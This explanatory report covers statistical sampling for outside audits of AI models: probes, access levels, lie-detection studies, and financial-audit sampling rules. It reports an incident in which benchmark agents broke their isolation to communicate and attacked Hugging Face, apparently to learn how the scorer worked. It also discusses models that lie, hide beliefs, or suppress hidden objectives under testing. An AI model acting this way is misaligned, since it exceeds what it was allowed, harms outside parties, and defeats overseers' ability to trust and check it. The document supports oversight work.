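# How outside auditors with little compute can draw statistically valid conclusions about the inside of an AI model

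## What are outside auditors of AI models asked to establish, and what are they given to work with?

An outside audit of an AI model is an examination by a person or body (the auditor) independent of the company that built it (the developer), ending in a conclusion that other people can rely on. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and decides what the auditor may see. Governments, customers and the public want to know about the company, such as whether it follows its own safety policy. They also want to know about the model, such as whether it would help with a cyberattack, behaves differently when tested, or states things that its internal computation marks as false. Documents and interviews can answer many questions about the company, but questions about the model require tests of its behaviour and sometimes an examination of the numbers inside it.

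### Inside a model

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, is a long calculation. A network small enough to work through by hand takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and computes:

- h₁ = max(0, 2a − b)
- h₂ = max(0, b − a)
- output = 3h₁ + h₂

The multipliers (2, −1, 1, −1, 3 and 1) are the weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the input. The intermediate results h₁ and h₂ are activations, which the network computes afresh for every input. Together they form one layer, and the output forms another. One run of the whole calculation on one input is a forward pass. Two forward passes look like this:

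| Input (a, b) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| (0, 9) | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The network reached 9 by a different route in each run, which an auditor can see from the activations but not from the outputs. To measure what h₁ causes, an auditor can take its value from the second run, 0, and put it into the first, a method called activation patching. The output drops from 9 to 0. Setting h₁ to 0 on the second input changes nothing, because it was already 0. So "h₁ drives the output" is true on the first input and false on the second, and a claim about a component means little unless the auditor states which inputs it covers.

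A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. In the toy network, h₂ is zero exactly when *a* is at least as large as *b*, so a probe could use h₂ to determine whether this is the case, even though it cannot be determined from the output. With a real model, the auditor collects activations on examples with known answers, such as replies known to be honest or dishonest, and fits the classifier to those activations and answers.

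Real models differ from the toy mainly in scale. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each forward pass yields a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights in 126 layers. Each layer has 128 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, so the model has 16,128 heads in all. It passes 16,384 numbers per token from each layer to the next, or about two million activations per token, not counting those computed within the layers. Besides heads, auditors can examine whole layer blocks, learned features (patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable) and the connections between parts. A circuit is a subset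 of these parts that researchers argue carries out a particular behaviour.

How much of this an auditor can examine depends first on the access level.

| Access level | What the auditor sees | What that allows |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The model's replies | Testing behaviour on inputs of the auditor's choice |
| Output probabilities | How likely each possible next token was | Seeing how close the model came to a different answer |
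| Some or all activations | Intermediate numbers for each input | Probes, and patching if the developer also lets the auditor write values back in |
| Weights | Every number that training set | Independent forward passes, altering or retraining the model, any internal method |

How much each increase in access improves an audit is an empirical question, and the gains may not follow the order of the table. Practical terms also matter, since full weights on a locked machine for two days may be less useful than activations for a month.

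### What makes a conclusion statistically valid

An auditor can run only a limited number of forward passes, so they examine a sample of the items that a claim concerns and use it to draw a conclusion about the full set, called the population. Suppose a developer has logged a million replies, and the auditor wants to know on what share of them a lie probe would fire. The auditor draws 200 replies at random and the probe fires on 10, which gives an estimate of 5%. Another draw of 200 would probably have given a slightly different figure, so the auditor also reports a range, which is 2.4% to 9.0% at a 95% confidence level by the standard exact calculation. The confidence level means that if the auditor repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true share.

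The size of the population hardly affects the width of the range. Two hundred random replies would give practically the same range even if they were drawn from a hundred million, so an auditor with a small budget can still get a useful estimate. But a more precise estimate needs a larger sample, and halving the width of the range takes roughly four times as many replies.

A conclusion is statistically valid when its stated error rate holds, so that an auditor who claims 95% confidence is wrong at most 5% of the time. For the rate to hold, the auditor has to select items at random, with a known probability for each, rather than by the developer's convenience or the auditor's hunches. The auditor also has to choose the population and the exact quantity to estimate (the estimand) without letting the results influence the choice. The calculation has to account for the rule used to decide when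 to stop collecting data. If an auditor reads replies until a striking one turns up, then computes a range as if the number of replies had been fixed in advance, the range's error rate is unknown.

Even a valid range covers only sampling risk, the chance of being wrong because the auditor examined only part of the replies. Suppose the probe misses half of all lies and never fires on an honest reply. If 10% of the million replies are lies, running the probe on all of them would still give 5%. The risk of this kind of error is called non-sampling risk, and a bigger sample doesn't reduce it. The frame, the list from which the auditor draws the sample, can cause a similar error if it is incomplete. For example, a log of customers' conversations leaves out whatever the model did inside the company.

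Claims about model internals often involve two populations, the model's components and its inputs. The claim that a particular attention head plays no part in deception covers one component over many inputs, while the claim that no attention head does covers every head over many inputs. An auditor who has tested forty heads on a hundred prompts has checked only a small fraction of the cases covered by the second claim.

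### What governments and companies have asked for

Outside audits became a political matter in the United States in September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that AI companies had disclosed new cases of agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) breaching outside systems during tests. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls, with a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement. He also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models",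 which fairly describes the technical difficulty.

Under deadlines announced on 3 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first compliance review by an independent board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White House describes their task as "to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. As reported, the commitments do not specify what access the auditor gets, how much it must examine, what risk of error is tolerable or how much assurance its report should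 give. A company could apparently meet the deadline either by hiring a firm to review its paperwork or by giving a technical team the model's weights.

Existing law is not much more specific. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that an emerging consensus on frontier AI rules centres on safety frameworks that developers adopt and publish. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to commission an audit. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk to evaluate and adversarially test them, and it allows the European Commission to request access to a model for its own evaluation.

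The US House's proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte in July, would go further. A large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with its own framework, and could not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor would get timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information it reasonably needs. The access clause does not list model weights or activations, although the bill defines weights and counts their theft as a critical safety incident. The developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. The very largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The verifier would report at least every six months and describe any material limit on its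 access.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. California's law and New York's RAISE Act also tie the term to a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Lawmakers are therefore asking about rare and severe events, which are among the hardest things to learn about from a sample.

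None of this is federal law yet. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by 4 December Representative Lori Trahan had put forward a revised FRONTIER Act and two rival bills had appeared. The revised bill and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent verifiers, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

### Six days at OpenAI

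*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the most instructive recent document on what outside auditors get in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark where each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find clues about how the benchmark's scorer worked.

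Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, rather than the two days originally planned. They had agreed seven questions with OpenAI beforehand, one of them at OpenAI's request, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. Questions out of scope included whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

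Around 95% of the agents were instances of one internal research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI had deactivated it and stated that its own researchers could not use it either. METR therefore worked from a written record of past runs, including the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they went. This record was richer than what most outsiders see, but it did not let METR try new inputs, which an auditor with outputs-only access can do.

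For its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of intrusion. That search over-represented agents that intruded, so the set could not show what share of all agents behaved in any particular way. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, found by searching for the message board's address. METR then drew 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to a transcript, and concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. A random sample of 100 supports a claim of "more than 95%", at 95% confidence, if at most one message cannot be traced.

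A smaller sample in the same investigation gave a less precise estimate. Of 30 agent runs drawn at random, 9 (30%) had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent, with a 95% range of about 15% to 49%. This shows that the coordinator mattered, but the range is far too wide to tell whether it reached a fifth of the agents or nearly half.

Non-sampling risk was the larger worry. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, so even their computing budget depended on the developer. The analysis agents made mistakes that took time to find; one missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied, and about 5% of the agents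 in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty into the public one. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR also discloses that it considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again when it made judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings.

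METR at least knew that something had happened and roughly when. An auditor hired under the accord may have no incident to start from. The auditor has a few days or weeks, and whatever computing power and access the developer grants, to examine a model with perhaps hundreds of billions of weights and an unlimited supply of possible inputs. That is enough to examine only a small part, but the auditor has to reach a conclusion about the whole. The developer's engineers may object that a damaging result came from an unlucky sample or a faulty method, and critics may suspect that a reassuring one came from evidence the developer picked. To answer either objection, the auditor must be able to state what the claim covers, how the evidence was randomly selected, and how often such a procedure gives the wrong answer.

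## How much do access, data and compute each add to an audit?

Before an audit starts, the auditor and the developer have to agree on terms. The auditor may want deeper access to the model, more queries or more computing power. Developers often resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Most of the debate has been about access alone, and whether an auditor who sees only outputs can learn enough. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each of the three resources improves an audit and how much of one can replace another.

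### The case for looking inside

When Casper, Kolt and colleagues wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), outside auditors of leading models could, as far as the public knew, do little more than send inputs and read outputs. Casper and colleagues call this black-box access, and full access to a model's internals white-box access.

Their main argument is that auditors who query a model can prove a failure exists with one harmful reply, but can't rule out failures on untried inputs, however many harmless replies they get. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they tend to miss failures with unusual triggers.

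White-box access gives the auditor other ways to search. Gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, can guide the search for inputs that make the model fail. Retraining the model on a few examples can bring back a harmful ability that the developer had suppressed. The auditor can also study what the model represents. For example, if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user seemed conservative or liberal, the model could not be pandering to the user's politics.

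That last example is weaker than it looks, because a classifier can fail simply by being a poor classifier. The test would also rarely clear a model, since a competent language model will almost certainly register a political statement in its prompt whether or not it goes on to pander. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models. Their point about finite queries applies only to claims about every possible input. An auditor who draws queries at random from a stated population can still bound the failure rate in that population.

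Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make a narrower argument that random sampling does not answer. They consider claims that a model lacks some hidden property, such as a secret objective. A model that has the objective but suppresses it during tests leaves the same record of outputs as a model that never had it. The record is then equally probable in both cases, and by Bayes' rule

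odds after the test = odds before the test × P(record | hidden objective) / P(record | no objective) = odds before the test × 1.

A longer record doesn't help, because the ratio stays at 1.

Seth and Sankarapu then look at 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compare the level of access implied by the evidence it accepts with the highest level that independent evaluators routinely get, and call any shortfall the audit gap. Each of the seven instruments they examine most closely has a gap for at least one of its claims. They rate California's SB 53 among the worst, because its claims about catastrophic risk depend on access that independent evaluators don't currently have. The ratings involve a good deal of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text.

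Seth and Sankarapu are also less critical of output tests than their title suggests. They consider such tests sufficient to show that a model has a capability, or to bound its bias. Even for hidden objectives, the ratio is exactly 1 only if the model suppresses the objective perfectly. A model that occasionally fails to suppress it will leave traces in a long enough record. The same reasoning applies inside the model, since a probe is useless if the activations it reads look the same whether or not the objective is present. They regard this as the strongest objection to their proposal, and therefore require three kinds of evidence together (a probe, activation patching, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training) so that the conclusion doesn't depend on a single method.

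In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) take a milder position, treating black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. They point out that it works on any kind of model and shows how the system would behave in practice. They do not settle when an auditor needs more access, a question Cen and two other researchers later studied by measurement.

### An exchange rate between resources

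The procedure of Goyal and colleagues has seven steps:

1. Choose a property to audit, ψ, such as how differently a model treats two groups of people.
2. Choose a score for how close the auditor comes to the truth.
3. Design a small neural network, h, that takes whatever the auditor can see, S, and outputs an estimate, h(S).
4. List the resources and the amounts of each to try. Here a combination is (ℓ, n, p), where ℓ is the access level, n the number of queries and p the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the auditor's network.
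5. Train and score the network at every combination.
6. Repeat with other network designs and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Connect the combinations that have equal scores.

The last step produces a set of level curves, each joining combinations of resources that give equally good results. If 3,000 queries with little access and 200 queries with more access lie on the same curve, the extra access lets the auditor use one-fifteenth as many queries without loss. If a curve runs parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource adds nothing. Goyal and colleagues call the auditor's network a probe at every access level, even where it reads only outputs.

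Only a researcher who already has every level of access and knows the true answers can run this procedure. It is meant to inform the terms of later audits. Goyal and colleagues tried it on three tasks, two of which use very small models.

The fairness task used 1,650 trained classifiers, each with five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters. One input marks which of two groups a person belongs to, and the fairness gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' average predictions. The auditor's network had to estimate this gap from between 4 and 100 queries and the classifier's responses to them. With moderately large auditor networks, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the auditor's network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while adding access to the classifier's hidden layers (those between input and output) reduced it by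 only 0.01 to 0.03.

That is expected, because the gap is defined by the outputs. An auditor could skip the network and subtract one group's average output from the other's. With 50 random queries per group, the 95% margin of error would be at most about ±0.20 for any classifier. The trained network has no such guarantee, and it must be trained on more than a thousand similar classifiers with known gaps.

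In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query and reports the classifier's response to a different input, for instance to hide bias. Goyal and colleagues chose substitute inputs that flip the prediction but leave the classifier's confidence about the same. The auditor's network gives each response a suspicion score, and the researchers evaluated these scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three manipulated responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the manipulated response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

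When the auditor saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. Averaged over the other resources, access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, and access to the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, presumably because it retains information about which input the developer really used. Beyond about 100 queries per classifier, more data added little, and larger networks rarely helped.

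Access matters here, but an auditor who had the weights could simply run the query and compare the answers. The study gives auditors no access beyond reading activations, so it doesn't test the retraining and gradient-guided searches that Casper and colleagues rely on for much of their case.

### Lies in four language models

The third task is closer to a real audit. Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a dataset of lies and honest replies that Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. The transcripts come from four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the part used for training, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Dakar is the name of a city. Separate instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it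 otherwise answers correctly.

The probe received the question and the reply but never the instructions. At the lowest access level it had only the text. The next level added eight summary figures drawn mostly from the output probabilities, and further levels added the activations of hidden layers at six depths, beginning with one near the output. Goyal and colleagues varied the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 and kept each statement out of either training or testing. They ran each combination 64 times, with eight draws of the data and eight random starting points for the probe. With the largest probe, the average AUROCs were:

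| Model | Text only, 3,000 transcripts | Text and probabilities, 3,000 | One hidden layer added, 100 | One hidden layer added, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layers did slightly worse (0.90) than 100 transcripts with one hidden layer (0.92). Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Goyal and colleagues conclude that access matters most for this task, that its returns diminish fast, and that more data does not fully make up for missing access.

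However, the average depends heavily on Qwen. Without it, the 3,000 transcripts come out slightly ahead. On Mistral, the probe needed about 180 transcripts with a hidden layer to match 3,000 without one, so access to the layer reduced the data needed by a factor of roughly seventeen. The factor was about thirty on Gemma, and higher than the study could measure on Llama and Qwen. An auditor can't know the factor for a new model in advance, and a rule based on one model could be badly wrong for another.

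A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 or even 0.98 may also be less useful in practice than that figure suggests. Suppose the scores of lies and of honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor sets the threshold to flag 1% of honest replies. The detector then catches about 30% of lies at an AUROC of 0.90, 37% at 0.92, and 72% at 0.98.

This study uses "compute" in an unusual sense, to mean the size of the auditor's own network, which ranges from about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters for the lie task. It excludes the computation needed to run the audited models. Running all 20,798 transcripts through the four models took only 2.4 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip), because the replies already existed and each transcript needed a single forward pass. Training the probes for the whole grid took 458 GPU-hours. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most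 0.035 when data was plentiful, and logistic regression, a very simple classifier, did as well as the best network almost everywhere. The finding that compute adds little therefore means that a lie probe can be tiny. It doesn't show whether an auditor would gain from more forward passes. The closest evidence on that comes from varying the amount of data.

The study may understate how much new statements would add. The training part of the dataset has only 482 statements, and by 3,000 transcripts every probe had already been trained on all the statements available for training. Transcripts added after that only contained more replies about the same statements.

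The measured contribution of each layer also depends on the order in which the researchers added them. They started from the output and kept each layer as they added deeper ones, so anything that both the layer nearest the output and deeper layers could supply is attributed to the layer nearest the output. A developer who offered only a middle layer might be offering nearly as much.

The contour plots need more caution than the averages because they show the best of 64 runs for each combination, picked by its score on the test set. A real auditor gets one run and has no answer key for picking a better one. The difference between the best run and the average is modest for most combinations. For Mistral with text only and a small probe, the average was 0.78 and the best run 0.81. The difference can be much larger where results are unstable. For example, with 100 transcripts, one hidden layer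 and the smallest probe, the scores on Qwen had a standard deviation of 0.13 across random starting points. The figures in the table avoid this bias because they average all 64 runs.

### Lies of a different kind

All those results are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the same probes, without retraining, on other parts of Liars' Bench. In one, a user states a harmful purpose, such as a cyberattack, and asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question. The model lies by denying that it does. In another, such a user asks for the answer itself and the model picks an option it would not otherwise choose. In the "convincing game", the model claims a character trait opposite to the one it normally ascribes to itself. With full access and 3,000 training transcripts, the AUROCs were:

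| Kind of lie | Mistral | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying knowledge | 0.68 | – | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Denying knowledge, compared only with honest denials | 0.69 | – | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Picking a wrong option | 0.47 | – | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Convincing game | – | 0.79 | 0.81 | – |

The average is 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the original kind of lie. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a probe scoring 0.67 would catch about 4% of lies if it were set to flag 1% of honest replies. Seth and Sankarapu propose that a probe should score at least 0.95 on new scenarios before it counts as evidence. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, the probes reach that threshold on all four models for the familiar kind of lie, but they fall below it in every cell of this table.

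With full access, the average AUROC on new kinds of lie fell slightly as training data increased, from 0.70 with 300 transcripts to 0.67 with 3,000. For Llama and Mistral, the probe scored higher on the wrong-option lies with output probabilities alone than with hidden layers added. This is probably because the probe learned details specific to instructed lying, perhaps including traces of the instruction to lie.

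A narrow margin of error can mislead when it comes from tests on only one kind of lie. When Goyal and colleagues redrew the training and test data for the largest probe at full access, the AUROC typically moved by about 0.002. When they changed the kind of lie, it fell by 0.32. The first figure is a fair estimate of a lie detector's uncertainty for instructed lies on true-or-false questions, but it badly understates the uncertainty for lying in general.

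Errors in the answer key may explain some of the fall. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) used another model to check Llama's wrong-option transcripts. That model disputed the answer marked as correct in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposed honest replies. If every dispute meant a wrong label, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77 on this set. Llama's 0.49 is far below that, so wrong labels can't explain the whole fall.

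Cooney and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, found a similar failure with a different method. They trained 13 models to hold a belief, for example that the user is female, use it in their reasoning, and deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Random guessing scores 0.5. A probe based on a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.85 on the underlying models when a prompt told them to lie, but 0.52 on the models trained to lie. The score of a new probe that reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?" fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65.

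The older probe's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. Its scores still tended to rank lies above honest replies, but the alarm threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary replies, was now in the wrong place. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it doesn't reveal this problem. The original results for that probe design also contained a threshold error. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that the design caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, but Cooney and colleagues got 73.2% after correcting how the code set the threshold.

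Training a probe on many kinds of lie may make it miss fewer lies, but when Cooney and colleagues trained the older design on more varied data, its median score on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. An auditor who finds that a probe misses some lies can sometimes correct the estimate, but only with a miss rate that applies to those lies.

### When outputs do as well

Goyal and colleagues give the outputs-only auditor a crude tool. Their network receives the reply as token frequencies compressed into 128 numbers. It has no information about word order or about facts such as whether Dakar is a city. A real auditor would more likely show the transcript to a strong language model and ask whether the reply is a lie. Part of the gain from hidden layers may therefore come from better understanding of the text, which an auditor could get without access to those layers.

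Cooney and colleagues compared probes on 31 models with a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read transcripts in which a prompt had told the model to lie. They removed that prompt before the judge read the transcripts. On Kimi K2.6, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 and the older probe 0.84. On Llama 3.3 70B, which does not, the judge had 0.53 and the probe 0.84. The probe also did better on Gemma 3 27B, with 0.81 against the judge's 0.60.

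All four language models in the exchange-rate study answer without first writing out their reasoning, so the study tests activations in the case where an auditor has the least other evidence to use. Most leading models now write out their reasoning. For an auditor of such a model, the full reasoning text may be more useful than a hidden layer, but the study's access levels don't include it. However, a model might learn to keep its lies out of that text. The judge still scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, but Cooney and colleagues had selected transcripts in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favours a judge that reads the reasoning.

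Other comparisons also suggest that internal access helps, but often only slightly. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) rated probes by how much they improve on monitoring from outputs, and Goyal and colleagues describe the result as a weak advantage for the probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, describes the results of direct comparisons so far as mixed.

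The evidence least favourable to white-box access comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They gave an AI agent one auditing tool at a time and counted how often it identified a behaviour that they had deliberately trained into a model. The most successful tools used only the model's outputs. On one group of models, the agent's success rate was 40.2% with no special tool and averaged 46.9% across five white-box tools. On another group, both figures were about 34%.

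These results probably differ from the lie-detection results because of what the auditor knew at the start. The lie probes were built to answer a precise question, with at least a hundred labelled examples, and under those conditions a single layer of activations helped a great deal. The agents in *AuditBench* had to work out what was wrong with the model before they could look for it. An auditor who asks a developer for activations should therefore be able to name the property the activations are meant to reveal, and should have labelled examples of it in more than one form.

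## What do auditing standards require of someone who checks only a part?

Financial auditors, like AI auditors with little compute, have long had to draw conclusions about a whole after examining a small part of it. A company may record millions of transactions in a year, and its auditor checks only a small share of them. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2315*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit corporation that Congress created to oversee such audits. The rules in *AS 2315* date from 1983. Many other countries use International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 530, which regulators publish in national editions such as the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009) and IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022). Most auditors of private American companies follow AU-C 530. The three standards differ little on the points that matter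 here.

The rules are also stable. The PCAOB will amend only the paragraph of AS 2315 on non-sampling risk, on 15 December 2026. The Ohio Society of CPAs (2025) lists AS 2315 among many standards that change along with QC 1000, a new standard on audit firms' quality control, and the PCAOB has since confirmed the date. The IAASB, the international standard-setter, is consulting on three related standards until the same day in *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*, but ISA 530 is not one of them.

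### Two ways to be wrong

A sample can lead an auditor to two kinds of wrong conclusion. In an incorrect acceptance, the auditor concludes that the accounts are sound when they contain a material error, meaning one large enough to matter to the people who rely on them. In an incorrect rejection, the auditor concludes that there is a material error when there is none. The standards treat incorrect acceptance as more serious because it tends to lead to a wrong audit opinion. An incorrect rejection usually leads only to extra work, as IAASA explains, because the auditor investigates further and finds that the accounts were fine.

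An AI auditor may have no time for more tests after two days on a developer's premises, so a false alarm could end up in the report. The auditor therefore has to keep both risks low when planning the sample.

Financial auditors test a company's figures and also its controls, which are its procedures for preventing errors. If a manager has to approve every payment, a payment without approval is a deviation. Before sampling, the auditor sets a tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviations that would still support a favourable conclusion. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less if the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more if other evidence supports the same conclusion. For an AI developer, a control might be a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and each dangerous request that gets through would be a deviation.

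### How many items are enough

Suppose a share *p* of all items is faulty. One random item is clean with probability 1 − p, and *n* random items are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who gives a favourable conclusion only if every item is clean wants that to happen at most 5% of the time when *p* is at the tolerable rate. So

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a tolerable rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 items. As a rough rule, *n* is 3 divided by the tolerable rate.

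An auditor who wants to allow one fault has to add the probability of finding exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

At 5%, the smallest sample that satisfies this is 93.

| Tolerable rate | Sample size, no fault allowed | Sample size, one fault allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If the model has to write a new 500-token reply for each item, 59 items take about 30,000 forward passes and 2,995 take about 1.5 million.

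A plan that allows no faults needs the smallest sample, but it often fails populations that are acceptable. If the tolerable fault rate is 5% and the true rate is only 1%, a sample of 59 items will contain at least one fault, and so fail, 45% of the time. With 93 items and one fault allowed, the chance of failing falls to 24%. Auditors therefore use what they know of the controls, or examine a few items, to estimate the fault rate before they choose a sample size. If they expect some faults, they plan for a larger sample.

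The PCAOB gives an example close to the first row of the table. It accepts that finding no deviations in a sample of 60 can support a tolerable rate of 5%, and that finding two or more may not. It leaves the case of a single deviation to the auditor's judgement. But when the true rate is 5%, a sample of 60 contains at most one deviation 19% of the time, so an auditor who accepted a single deviation would be taking nearly four times the usual risk.

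These calculations require random selection. Under ISA 530, sampling is statistical only if the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results. Anything else is non-statistical, or judgemental, sampling. The standards allow both, but only a statistical sample lets the auditor state a risk of error. The PCAOB expects a judgemental sample to be about as large as a well-designed statistical one, or larger.

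The standards also limit how far anyone can dismiss faults. In a test of controls, an auditor who can't examine a selected item, perhaps because the company has lost the paperwork, ordinarily counts it as a deviation. An AI auditor could do the same with a transcript that the developer withholds. Under ISA 530, an auditor may treat a fault as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has established with a high degree of certainty that the fault isn't representative of the population. A developer who dismisses a bad reply as a one-off glitch would have to meet that test. If several faults share a feature, such as a location or a period, the auditor may examine every item that has it. The auditor also has to consider whether the faults were deliberate.

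### Errors in money

When auditors test amounts rather than controls, they have to project the errors in the sample to the whole population it came from. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is one-twentieth of the items, so the projected overstatement is $60,000. The auditor then compares the projection with the tolerable misstatement, which is the tolerable rate's equivalent in dollars, and allows for sampling risk. If the tolerable misstatement is $50,000, a projection of $10,000 is reassuring, but the true figure could easily exceed the limit if the projection is $45,000.

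Another way to project is to apply the percentage of the sample's value that was wrong to the whole account. If those 50 items made up $100,000 of a $1 million account, 3% of their value was wrong, so the projected error would be $30,000, half the first figure. An auditor who chooses the method after seeing the results can therefore influence the answer.

Auditors sometimes skip this step because the error in the sample looks small. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by reporting only that a random sample of 200 replies from a million contained three bad ones. Projected to the full million, that is 15,000 bad replies, with a 95% range of roughly 3,000 to 43,000.

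In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor treats each dollar in the ledger as an item, draws dollars at random and examines the invoices that contain them. This selects invoices in proportion to their size, so one for $10,000 is about ten times as likely to be examined as one for $1,000. Suppose a $1 million account has 1,000 invoices, including one for $500,000. A random sample of 59 invoices would miss that invoice 94% of the time, while a random sample of 59 dollars would almost certainly include it.

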